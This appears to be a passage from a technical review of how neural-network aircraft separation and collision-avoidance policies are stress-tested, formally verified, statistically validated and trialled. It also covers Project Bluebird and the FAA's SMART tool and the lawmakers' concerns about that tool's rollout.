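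In tests with five adversaries and no communication loss, 5.30 aircraft failed per episode. After Guo and colleagues added a single out-of-contact aircraft, the failures that didn't involve it rose to 8.13. This also suggests that the first adversary missed many failures that were possible in its traffic. Even the hybrid search, which could also use five adversaries, found at most 7.00. Against a much safer policy, an equally weak adversary might have found no failures, and a developer could have mistaken that for evidence of safety.

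A search is also limited to what its simulator includes. Lee and colleagues used sensors without noise, and the aircraft in the 2023 study couldn't leave their routes. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, points out that neither stress testing nor random simulation necessarily covers every scenario, so neither guarantees safety.

### What a proof about a network covers

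Formal verification can rule out failures, but only for a precisely stated property. Its best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, which advises turns to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The original design stored its advice in a large table, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) lists each network's five inputs as the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to either side, and the system follows the advisory with the lowest score.

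A property consists of an input region and a condition on the outputs. One of the ten standard ACAS Xu properties covers every input that meets these limits:

- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away
- it is within 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead
- it is flying almost directly towards the ownship
- the ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's at least 960

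"Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score anywhere in this region. A proof covers every point in the region, whereas a test could sample a million points and still miss a violation between them.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to formally verify networks of this size. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, and each unit is either on or off, with an output of zero when off. Once a program fixes which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear formula that standard methods can check. There are 2³⁰⁰ on–off patterns, too many to check one by one, but many units can't switch within a small input region. Modern tools calculate bounds on the outputs, and if these don't settle the question, they split the region or fix another unit and try again. They either prove the property, find an input that violates it, or run out of time without an answer.

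These tools have improved greatly. The early checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check, proving the property in 139 and finding a violation in the other 47.

Verification tools can have bugs. In the same ACAS Xu tests, three other tools gave a total of 50 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect. Of these, 46 came from one tool with a fault in how it reported violations. A safety case should therefore not depend on a single tool. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

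### From one decision to a whole encounter

The property above also shows that a proof about one decision may establish little about safety. At those speeds, the two aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second unless they are at different altitudes. A turn that late can hardly change anything. A network could satisfy the property and still have failed to advise a turn 30 seconds earlier, when it would have helped.

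Showing that the aircraft stay apart requires closed-loop verification, which includes their movement, because each piece of advice changes the aircraft's path and the new positions become the next input. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the goal as proving that no unsafe state is reachable from any allowed starting state within a fixed time. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) does this with deliberately enlarged sets of reachable states. If these sets contain no NMAC, none can occur in the model, but an NMAC found in them may be real or may result from the enlargement.

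Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions. They rounded the network's inputs to a grid, so that each grid cell had one advisory, and looked for earlier states from which the advice led to a collision. They found the early neural-network prototype of ACAS Xu unsafe even with perfect sensors, immediate responses, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flew straight. Because the system failed under such favourable conditions, these assumptions strengthen the result, though they would weaken a proof of safety.

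### Attention networks shared by many aircraft

Attention no longer rules out formal verification. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list two tools that support transformers, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT. The 2026 competition included two image-recognition transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. But their designers had kept them shallow and simplified them to make verification easier, and the properties allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range. Verifying the policy over a useful range of traffic would have to allow far larger changes in its inputs.

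Attention makes the calculated limits looser. D2MAV-A takes a weighted average of the intruders' descriptions, and both the weights and the descriptions depend on the input. If each of three weights could be as high as 0.6, a tool that calculates each weight's limits separately would allow a total of 1.8, although the weights always add up to 1. With such loose limits, the tool may have to split the region many times before it can prove a true property.

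Splitting input ranges takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so cutting every range in half gives 32 smaller regions. D2MAV-A has five for the ownship and seven for each intruder, or 145 with 20 intruders, and halving them all gives about 4 × 10⁴³ regions. Good tools split only the inputs that matter most, but in dense traffic many of them may matter. A region defined by separate limits on each input also includes impossible traffic, as DODA's disturbed copies do, and a violation found there is not evidence of a problem in real flights. A proof for five intruders also doesn't automatically cover six.

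A correct advisory is also harder to define. At a crossing, either aircraft may slow down as long as the other doesn't do the same. The property therefore has to cover two copies of the network, each receiving its own view of the same traffic. VNN-LIB 2.0, the property format introduced for the 2026 competition, can express conditions on several networks or on several uses of one network. But D2MAV-A outputs probabilities, so a useful property would have to limit the chance that both aircraft receive the same advisory.

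The full closed-loop problem is much larger. In a nine-minute manoeuvre with 30 aircraft, the shared policy makes 1,350 decisions, and each can affect the inputs to later ones. None of the 30 benchmarks in the 2026 competition is a separation policy for many aircraft.

A more realistic first target for formal verification is one decision by two aircraft at a fixed crossing, within a narrow range of distances and speeds. A verification tool could check whether the policy reliably gives the aircraft different advisories when they are due at the crossing at the same time. This would show whether the policy lacks a convention for which aircraft gives way, but it wouldn't prove that the aircraft end up 3 nautical miles apart.

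## How to read simulation results before operational use

No proof yet covers a whole encounter among many aircraft, so developers have to estimate the failure rate by counting failures in simulation. Often they count none. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest failure probability that the clean runs leave plausible:

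p ≈ 3/n

In the 2021 study, Guo and colleagues report 50 simulations in which the policy with dropout got every aircraft through layout C. After 50 simulations without a loss of separation, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of simulations with a loss is 6 per cent. A policy that loses separation in one simulation out of 17 would still complete 50 without a loss about one time in 20.

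The same arithmetic applies to flight hours. Showing directly that accidents occur less than once in 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) takes about 30 million accident-free hours, or 3,400 years of non-stop flying by one aircraft. Showing compliance with ICAO's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 600 million. If one accident occurs during the test, the bound rises from 3/n to 4.7/n, so the test must be over 50% longer. If the developers then change the network, they must restart the count from zero, because the earlier hours tested a different network.

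The parallel version of BlueSky ran 100,000 training episodes in three to five hours. If 30 aircraft each spend 20 minutes in the sector, an episode contains 10 flight hours, so simulating 30 million flight hours would take four to six days at that rate. But these runs only show how often simulated aircraft fail in simulated airspace. If one real pilot in a hundred ignores the advice and no simulated pilot does, extra runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error caused by this difference.

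Testing the policy alone requires far fewer runs. In the earlier example, with a controller who catches 99 of every 100 failures, the policy could fail as often as once in 6,700 conflicts. About 20,000 independent conflicts without a failure would support the claim that it fails no more often than that. The rest of the safety case then depends on the controller's catch rate.

### Why 30 aircraft are not 30 tests

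Fifty simulations with 30 aircraft each contain 1,500 flights, and 3/1,500 is only 0.2 per cent. This bound is too low because flights in the same run affect one another. A loss of separation involves two aircraft, and one that slows down may cause trouble for the aircraft behind it. If the outcomes of aircraft in the same run have a correlation of ρ, then n runs with m aircraft each carry about as much information as

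nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent flights. With ρ = 0.1, the 1,500 flights are worth 385, and with ρ = 1 they are worth 50. When no aircraft fails, the data can't reveal ρ, so the safe choice is to count runs instead of flights. When there are failures, analysts can measure how much the number varies from run to run.

Fifty separate runs on one layout use the same routes and crossings, so they are a single sample of the layouts that aircraft might meet. More runs on layout C would not have predicted the result on layout D, where an average of 4.95 aircraft per simulation lost separation with the full DODA module, compared with 0.19 on C.

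Two networks trained in the same way from different random starting points can also behave differently. To show that a training method is reliable, researchers need results from several networks, but a safety case needs results from the particular network that will be in service.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling makes dangerous circumstances more common in simulation than in service, then gives each run a weight that corrects for this. If circumstances xᵢ have probability p(xᵢ) in service and q(xᵢ) in the simulation, the estimated failure probability is

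(1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 1 per cent of intruders ignore their advice and, independently, 1 per cent send their reports 20 seconds late. A developer raises both rates to 50 per cent in simulation. About 250 of 1,000 encounters then have both problems, and each has a weight of (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004. If 50 of those 250 fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0004/1,000, or 2 per 100,000 encounters. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.5 million encounters to produce 50 such failures.

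The result is easy to overstate because only about 250 of the simulated encounters had neither problem, although 98 per cent of encounters in service would have neither. Even with no failures among those 250, the failure rate for such encounters could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. The developer has measured one kind of failure well but still needs many more ordinary encounters to rule out others.

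Importance sampling also becomes unstable when the unusual events can occur at every decision. Suppose a developer raises the chance of an unexpected speed change from 1 to 10 per cent at each of 45 decisions. A run with no unexpected changes then has a weight of 73, and a run with ten has a weight of about 3 billionths. One failure in a run without unexpected changes could therefore dominate the estimate.

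Splitting avoids these weights. The developer keeps the runs in which two aircraft come within 6 nautical miles of each other, restarts several copies of each from that moment with new random events, and repeats this at 5, 4 and 3 nautical miles. If one run in ten reaches each new distance, four batches of 1,000 runs produce about 100 failures that each occur once in 10,000 encounters. Ordinary sampling would need a million runs to produce as many. Splitting works only if the copies can develop differently, so the simulator needs realistic variation in pilots, wind and position reports.

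An encounter model reduces the amount of simulation needed by leaving out uneventful flight. Analysts find close encounters in recorded traffic and build a statistical model of the aircraft's speeds, crossing angles and manoeuvres, from which the simulator draws new encounters. They then multiply the failure probability per encounter by the number of encounters per flight hour to get the failure rate per flight hour.

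Recorded traffic has its own bias because controllers had already separated most of the aircraft in it, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the controllers' instructions. A model made for collision avoidance, which acts in roughly the last minute, starts too late for speed advice that may have to begin 13 minutes before a crossing. Little recorded traffic exists for dense drone deliveries.

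### Assumptions that make results look better

Each assumption in the table can lower the number of simulated failures without making the policy safer.

| Assumption | What it leaves out | A test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical aircraft | one aircraft may be unable to slow as quickly as another expects | mix types, weights and speed limits |
| One shared policy | other aircraft may follow different conventions | pair policies that never trained together |
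| Exact, immediate compliance | a pilot who takes a minute to respond is following advice that is five decisions old | add delays and refusals |
| Fixed routes | aircraft turn to avoid storms or miss a turn | add diversions and route errors |
| No wind | a drone flying at its minimum of 7.5 metres per second still covers 17.5 with a tailwind of 10 | use recorded winds |
| Instant messages | reported positions are already old | add recorded delays and gaps |
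| Failed aircraft disappear | an aircraft may lose separation again | keep it in the simulation |

Some assumptions are hard to find in a paper. Zongo and colleagues include wind in their equations of motion but give no wind speeds when describing their tests. Other assumptions are well known to researchers. Aziz and Wei write that learned separation methods often overfit to particular airspace structures, which is a reason to test a policy on routes that were not in its training.

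*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* drops the assumptions that all aircraft are identical and use the same policy. Two delivery companies each fly ten drones over Frisco, near Dallas, on routes that merge in pairs and then meet at one intersection. One company's drones perform like Google Wing's Hummingbird, with a top speed of 45 metres per second, and detect traffic up to 1,000 metres away. The other's perform like Amazon's MK30, with a top speed of 30 metres per second, and detect traffic up to 750 metres away. Each company trains its own policy without sharing it.

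| Policies (faster fleet + slower fleet) | NMACs per episode | Drones finishing, out of 20 | Flight time in minutes (faster / slower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random + random | 7.99 | 3.96 | not reported |
| Rules + rules | 0.77 | 18.53 | 5.9 / 7.1 |
| Learned + learned | 0.22 | 19.55 | 7.2 / 8.9 |
| Learned + rules | 0.006 | 19.98 | 6.6 / 7.6 |

When both fleets used learned policies, most of the remaining NMACs were between drones from different companies (0.15 of 0.22 per episode). With random advice, only 1.23 of 7.99 were. Learning removed 99 per cent of the NMACs within each fleet but only 88 per cent of those between fleets. One plausible reason is that each policy had to adapt to another that kept changing during training. A fixed set of rules is easier to adapt to, which would also explain why a learned policy paired with rules did best.

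The study doesn't include a single policy shared by both fleets, so it can't show how much safety the companies lose by training separately. The two policies also trained in the same airspace for 2,500 episodes and could adapt to each other. A company entering the market later would bring a policy that neither had trained with. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, so they could test unfamiliar policies together, without further training, by pairing one company's policy from one run with the other company's policy from another. Of the 25 possible pairs, 20 did not train together.

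Giving both companies the faster drones had an unclear effect. With two learned policies, NMACs rose from 0.22 to 0.30 per episode, but the number of drones that finished also rose, from 19.55 to 19.79. The simulation removes both drones after an NMAC, so 0.30 NMACs should normally prevent about 0.60 drones from finishing. Only 0.21 did not finish, so one of the figures may be wrong.

Removing drones also distorts comparisons between places. At the final intersection, random advice led to 0.10 NMACs per episode and two learned policies led to 0.22. Random advice had the lower figure only because it had already caused so many NMACs at the merging points that few drones reached the intersection.

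A NASA project let drones leave their fixed routes. In *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that turns a drone by up to 45 degrees to either side of its route. At 20 metres per second, a 35-degree turn moves the drone 100 metres sideways in about 9 seconds. A speed change of 2.6 metres per second takes 39 seconds to open the same distance. Turns can therefore resolve conflicts that speed advice would have to address much earlier.

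The NASA test is also simpler than the drone-fleet simulations in other ways. It has only two drones, and only one of them manoeuvres, so they need no convention about who gives way. With no third aircraft, a turn can't lead into another conflict. The policy stops controlling the drone once it has a clear path to its destination. The reported closest distance covers only the time until then, although the drones may still be approaching each other. Yarramreddy and colleagues call their results preliminary and write that the policy needed more training.

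### Two tests of nearly the same policy

The 2026 papers by Zongo and colleagues and by Zongo and Wei show how much the test itself can affect a result. Both use the same drone model, NMAC distance and maximum position error, and test similar ordinary policies on similar routes. Yet the first paper reports about 18 NMACs per episode at R = 0.95, while the second reports 0.67 at R = 1.0, about 27 times fewer.

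The two meanings of R probably explain little of the difference, because at these levels nearly every report in both tests is wrong by nearly the maximum amount. Several other differences could matter more:

- The first adversary uses a trained network to choose its errors and often exaggerates danger, while the second always hides it.
- The first also adds heading errors.
- The first can reverse an error from one second to the next, which moves a reported position by 120 metres along one axis.
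- The second paper has about 65 drones per episode, while the first doesn't report a total.

The first paper also doesn't specify whether two drones that stay within 100 metres for ten seconds count as one NMAC or ten.

Zongo and Wei describe their adversary as a conservative choice that also covers less adversarial errors. The first paper's result casts doubt on this, because errors with almost the same limits seem to have been much more harmful. Testing one policy against both adversaries in identical traffic, with and without heading errors, would show which differences matter.

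The comparison also shows that "near zero" is imprecise. Zongo and colleagues use this phrase for their ordinary policy up to an R of about 0.25. Zongo and Wei report 0.19 NMACs per episode for their unfiltered policy at R = 0.25, a value that looks like zero on a graph scaled to show 18. If each of the 65 drones flies for a little over eight minutes, an episode contains about 9 flight hours, so 0.19 means one NMAC every 47 flight hours.

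The shaded bands in the two papers' graphs aren't comparable either. Zongo and colleagues show the standard deviation, which measures how much episodes differ, while Zongo and Wei show the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average. With 100 episodes, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so equally variable results would look much steadier in the second paper.

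### How a 90 per cent reduction can mislead

The 90 per cent reduction from Zongo and Wei's observation filter is an average over 21 equally weighted values of R from 0 to 1, but real drones would not spend equal time at each. Without corruption, the filter raised near mid-air collisions (NMACs) from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode.

Suppose signals are accurate in 95 per cent of episodes and the other 5 per cent are spread evenly over the corrupted levels. The filter would then raise the overall rate from about 0.03 to 0.08 NMACs per episode. On these figures, it would reduce the total only if more than about a fifth of episodes had corrupted signals. These estimates are rough because so few NMACs occurred without corruption, but they show why a report needs to include how common each test condition is in service.

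Choosing the best of several settings can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Zongo and Wei compared five values of the assumed error bound and highlighted 0.7, which worked well across the tested conditions. Running new episodes with that value fixed in advance would give a fairer estimate of the improvement.

The baseline also affects the percentage. With different drones in the two fleets, a pair of learned policies had 97 per cent fewer NMACs than random advice and 71 per cent fewer than the rules. Their NMAC rate was the same in both comparisons, at 0.22 per episode, or about one every 12 flight hours. The researchers had strengthened the rules because an earlier version understated what rule-based methods can do, which makes the 71 per cent more informative. The established MVP method similarly gave Vlaskin and colleagues a useful benchmark.

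A comparison with rules should also account for flight time. When both fleets had the faster drones, flights took about 7.5 minutes with learned policies and 5.05 minutes under the rules. Some of the safety improvement may have come from the delay. Allowing the rules to delay flights by the same amount would test this.

Papers can report different numbers of NMACs for the same flights just because they use different distance thresholds. Aziz and Wei count an NMAC when aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other, while the other drone papers discussed here use 100 metres. If closest distances are spread evenly over the first few hundred metres, the wider threshold gives about 50 per cent more NMACs.

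A report that gives the following details lets readers avoid most of these mistakes:

- the number of runs, flight hours, conflicts and failures, with uncertainty calculated from whole runs
- the distance threshold, how a long breach counts, and what happens to the aircraft afterwards
- results for each traffic and error condition, and how often that condition occurs in service
- the strongest simple alternative, with flight times and numbers of speed changes
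- every assumption about aircraft, pilots, routes, wind and messages
- whether the developers fixed the network and all settings before the final test

### From recorded traffic to limited service

Replaying recorded traffic is a low-effort first step beyond simulation. It exposes the policy to real speeds, winds and gaps in position reports. Developers can measure how often the traffic lies outside the declared domain and how often the advice changes. They can't see directly whether the advice would have worked, because the recorded aircraft don't respond to it. Simulating what would have happened next can help estimate this, but it brings back the simulator's assumptions. Work should stop if ordinary traffic often lies outside the domain or if the advice changes faster than crews can follow.

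The next trials put controllers and pilots in simulators and measure response times, refusals, radio use and how many deliberately wrong advisories they catch. Developers should then add the measured delays and refusals to the large simulations and recalculate the failure rate. If the new rate exceeds the limit, the system shouldn't move on to live traffic.

Flight tests with a few aircraft can reveal mechanical and communication problems. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* describes a learned system that calculated a path to separate two aircraft and sent it as waypoints. Its evaluation included a demonstration with a full-scale aeroplane. Such a demonstration can show that an aircraft is able to follow the system's instructions, but it contains too few encounters to estimate a failure rate.

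In silent operation, also called a shadow trial, the system receives live data but controllers don't see its advice. This tests the data connections and shows how the policy behaves on unusual days. In a sector with 20 conflicts an hour, the policy would meet 20,000 conflicts in about six weeks of continuous operation. But the controllers' own actions change the traffic, so only a simulation can estimate what would have happened if they had followed the advice. For example, the policy might advise slowing one aircraft for 13 minutes, but a controller might turn the other aircraft after three. The trial should stop if such simulations show that the advice would have caused losses of separation at more than the permitted rate, or if the system loses data without warning anyone.

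Project Bluebird is preparing for this kind of trial in the United Kingdom. It brings together the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the country's main air traffic control provider. *Bluebird* (2025) lists three goals: a probabilistic digital twin (a detailed simulation) of UK airspace, AI agents that learn to control traffic in it, and safe, trustworthy tools for air traffic control. The project covers air traffic control broadly, not only speed advice.

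The partners test their agents with an assessment inspired by a basic course for trainee controllers. Controllers can therefore judge the agents in a familiar way, but a pass is weaker evidence of competence for an agent than for a trainee. An examiner can expect a trainee who handles 20 varied exercises to handle similar ones, while an agent may fail after a small change in the route layout.

sUAS News' *Project Bluebird* (2021) described the project's original aim as the first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials, working with controllers. According to IBTimes UK, NATS research leader Richard Cannon later said the project aimed to run live shadow trials by its end in 2026. If these succeed, several years of trials in which AI works with people would probably follow before NATS considers a computer-controlled system. Cannon told Aerospace America that testing and validating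 agents can take a matter of months once the digital twin is in place. Testing with people will therefore probably take much longer than testing in simulation.

In August 2026, Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely*, by a Bluebird researcher, described a more limited role in which AI agents would monitor each sector and recommend instructions for a controller to assess. These accounts describe plans and don't report results from a live trial.

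After a successful shadow trial, controllers could use the advice in one simple sector at quiet times. They would need enough spare capacity to separate all the aircraft themselves if the system failed. This stage is the first to show whether pilots follow the advice in service, what happens when they do, and how controllers' trust changes over several months. The operator should suspend use after any loss of separation to which the advice may have contributed, and resume only when investigators understand the cause.

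Monitoring has to continue after the system enters wider service. Suppose the safety case allows one policy failure in 6,700 conflicts. If the true rate equals this limit, the chance of four or more failures in the first 6,700 conflicts is only 2 per cent. Four failures would therefore be a reasonable trigger for suspending the system, provided the operator sets it in advance. Monitoring should also track changes in traffic, sensor errors and controllers' refusals. A retrained network needs new tests, since its predecessor's record doesn't show how it will perform.

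### SMART and its rapid expansion

The FAA already uses an AI tool to plan air traffic flow, but not to separate aircraft. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) launched around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend changes to schedules and routes. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

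People review SMART's recommendations at several points. FAA specialists analyse the data and send recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them, and controllers remain responsible for separation, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* reports that the FAA also says SMART can't take over an aircraft.

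On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 centres that control en-route traffic. AVweb reports that lawmakers had asked in October about a planned 90-day evaluation. If that evaluation began at launch, it still had 40 days to run. In the FAA's early results, 180 rerouted flights saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These figures measure efficiency and don't show how the rerouting affected the number of conflicts.

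In the October letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), the signatories said they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports, and that some frontline staff had heard about the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. The controllers' union said it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). On 13 October, 23 House Democrats requested an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they wanted to know whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety and reliability, and that they questioned its decision to begin in congested airspace.

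House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, calling SMART "largely untested" and asking the FAA to describe its validation data by 30 November, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. Their letter cited a nearly five-hour nationwide ground stop on 13 November, which CNA attributes to an FAA telecommunications problem.

SMART could still affect separation indirectly by changing when and where aircraft meet. It would reduce conflicts if it spread flights out, but increase them if it sent more flights through the same crossing. Developers of learned speed advice would therefore have to test their policy on the traffic that SMART produces, since recordings from before September 2026 may no longer represent it.
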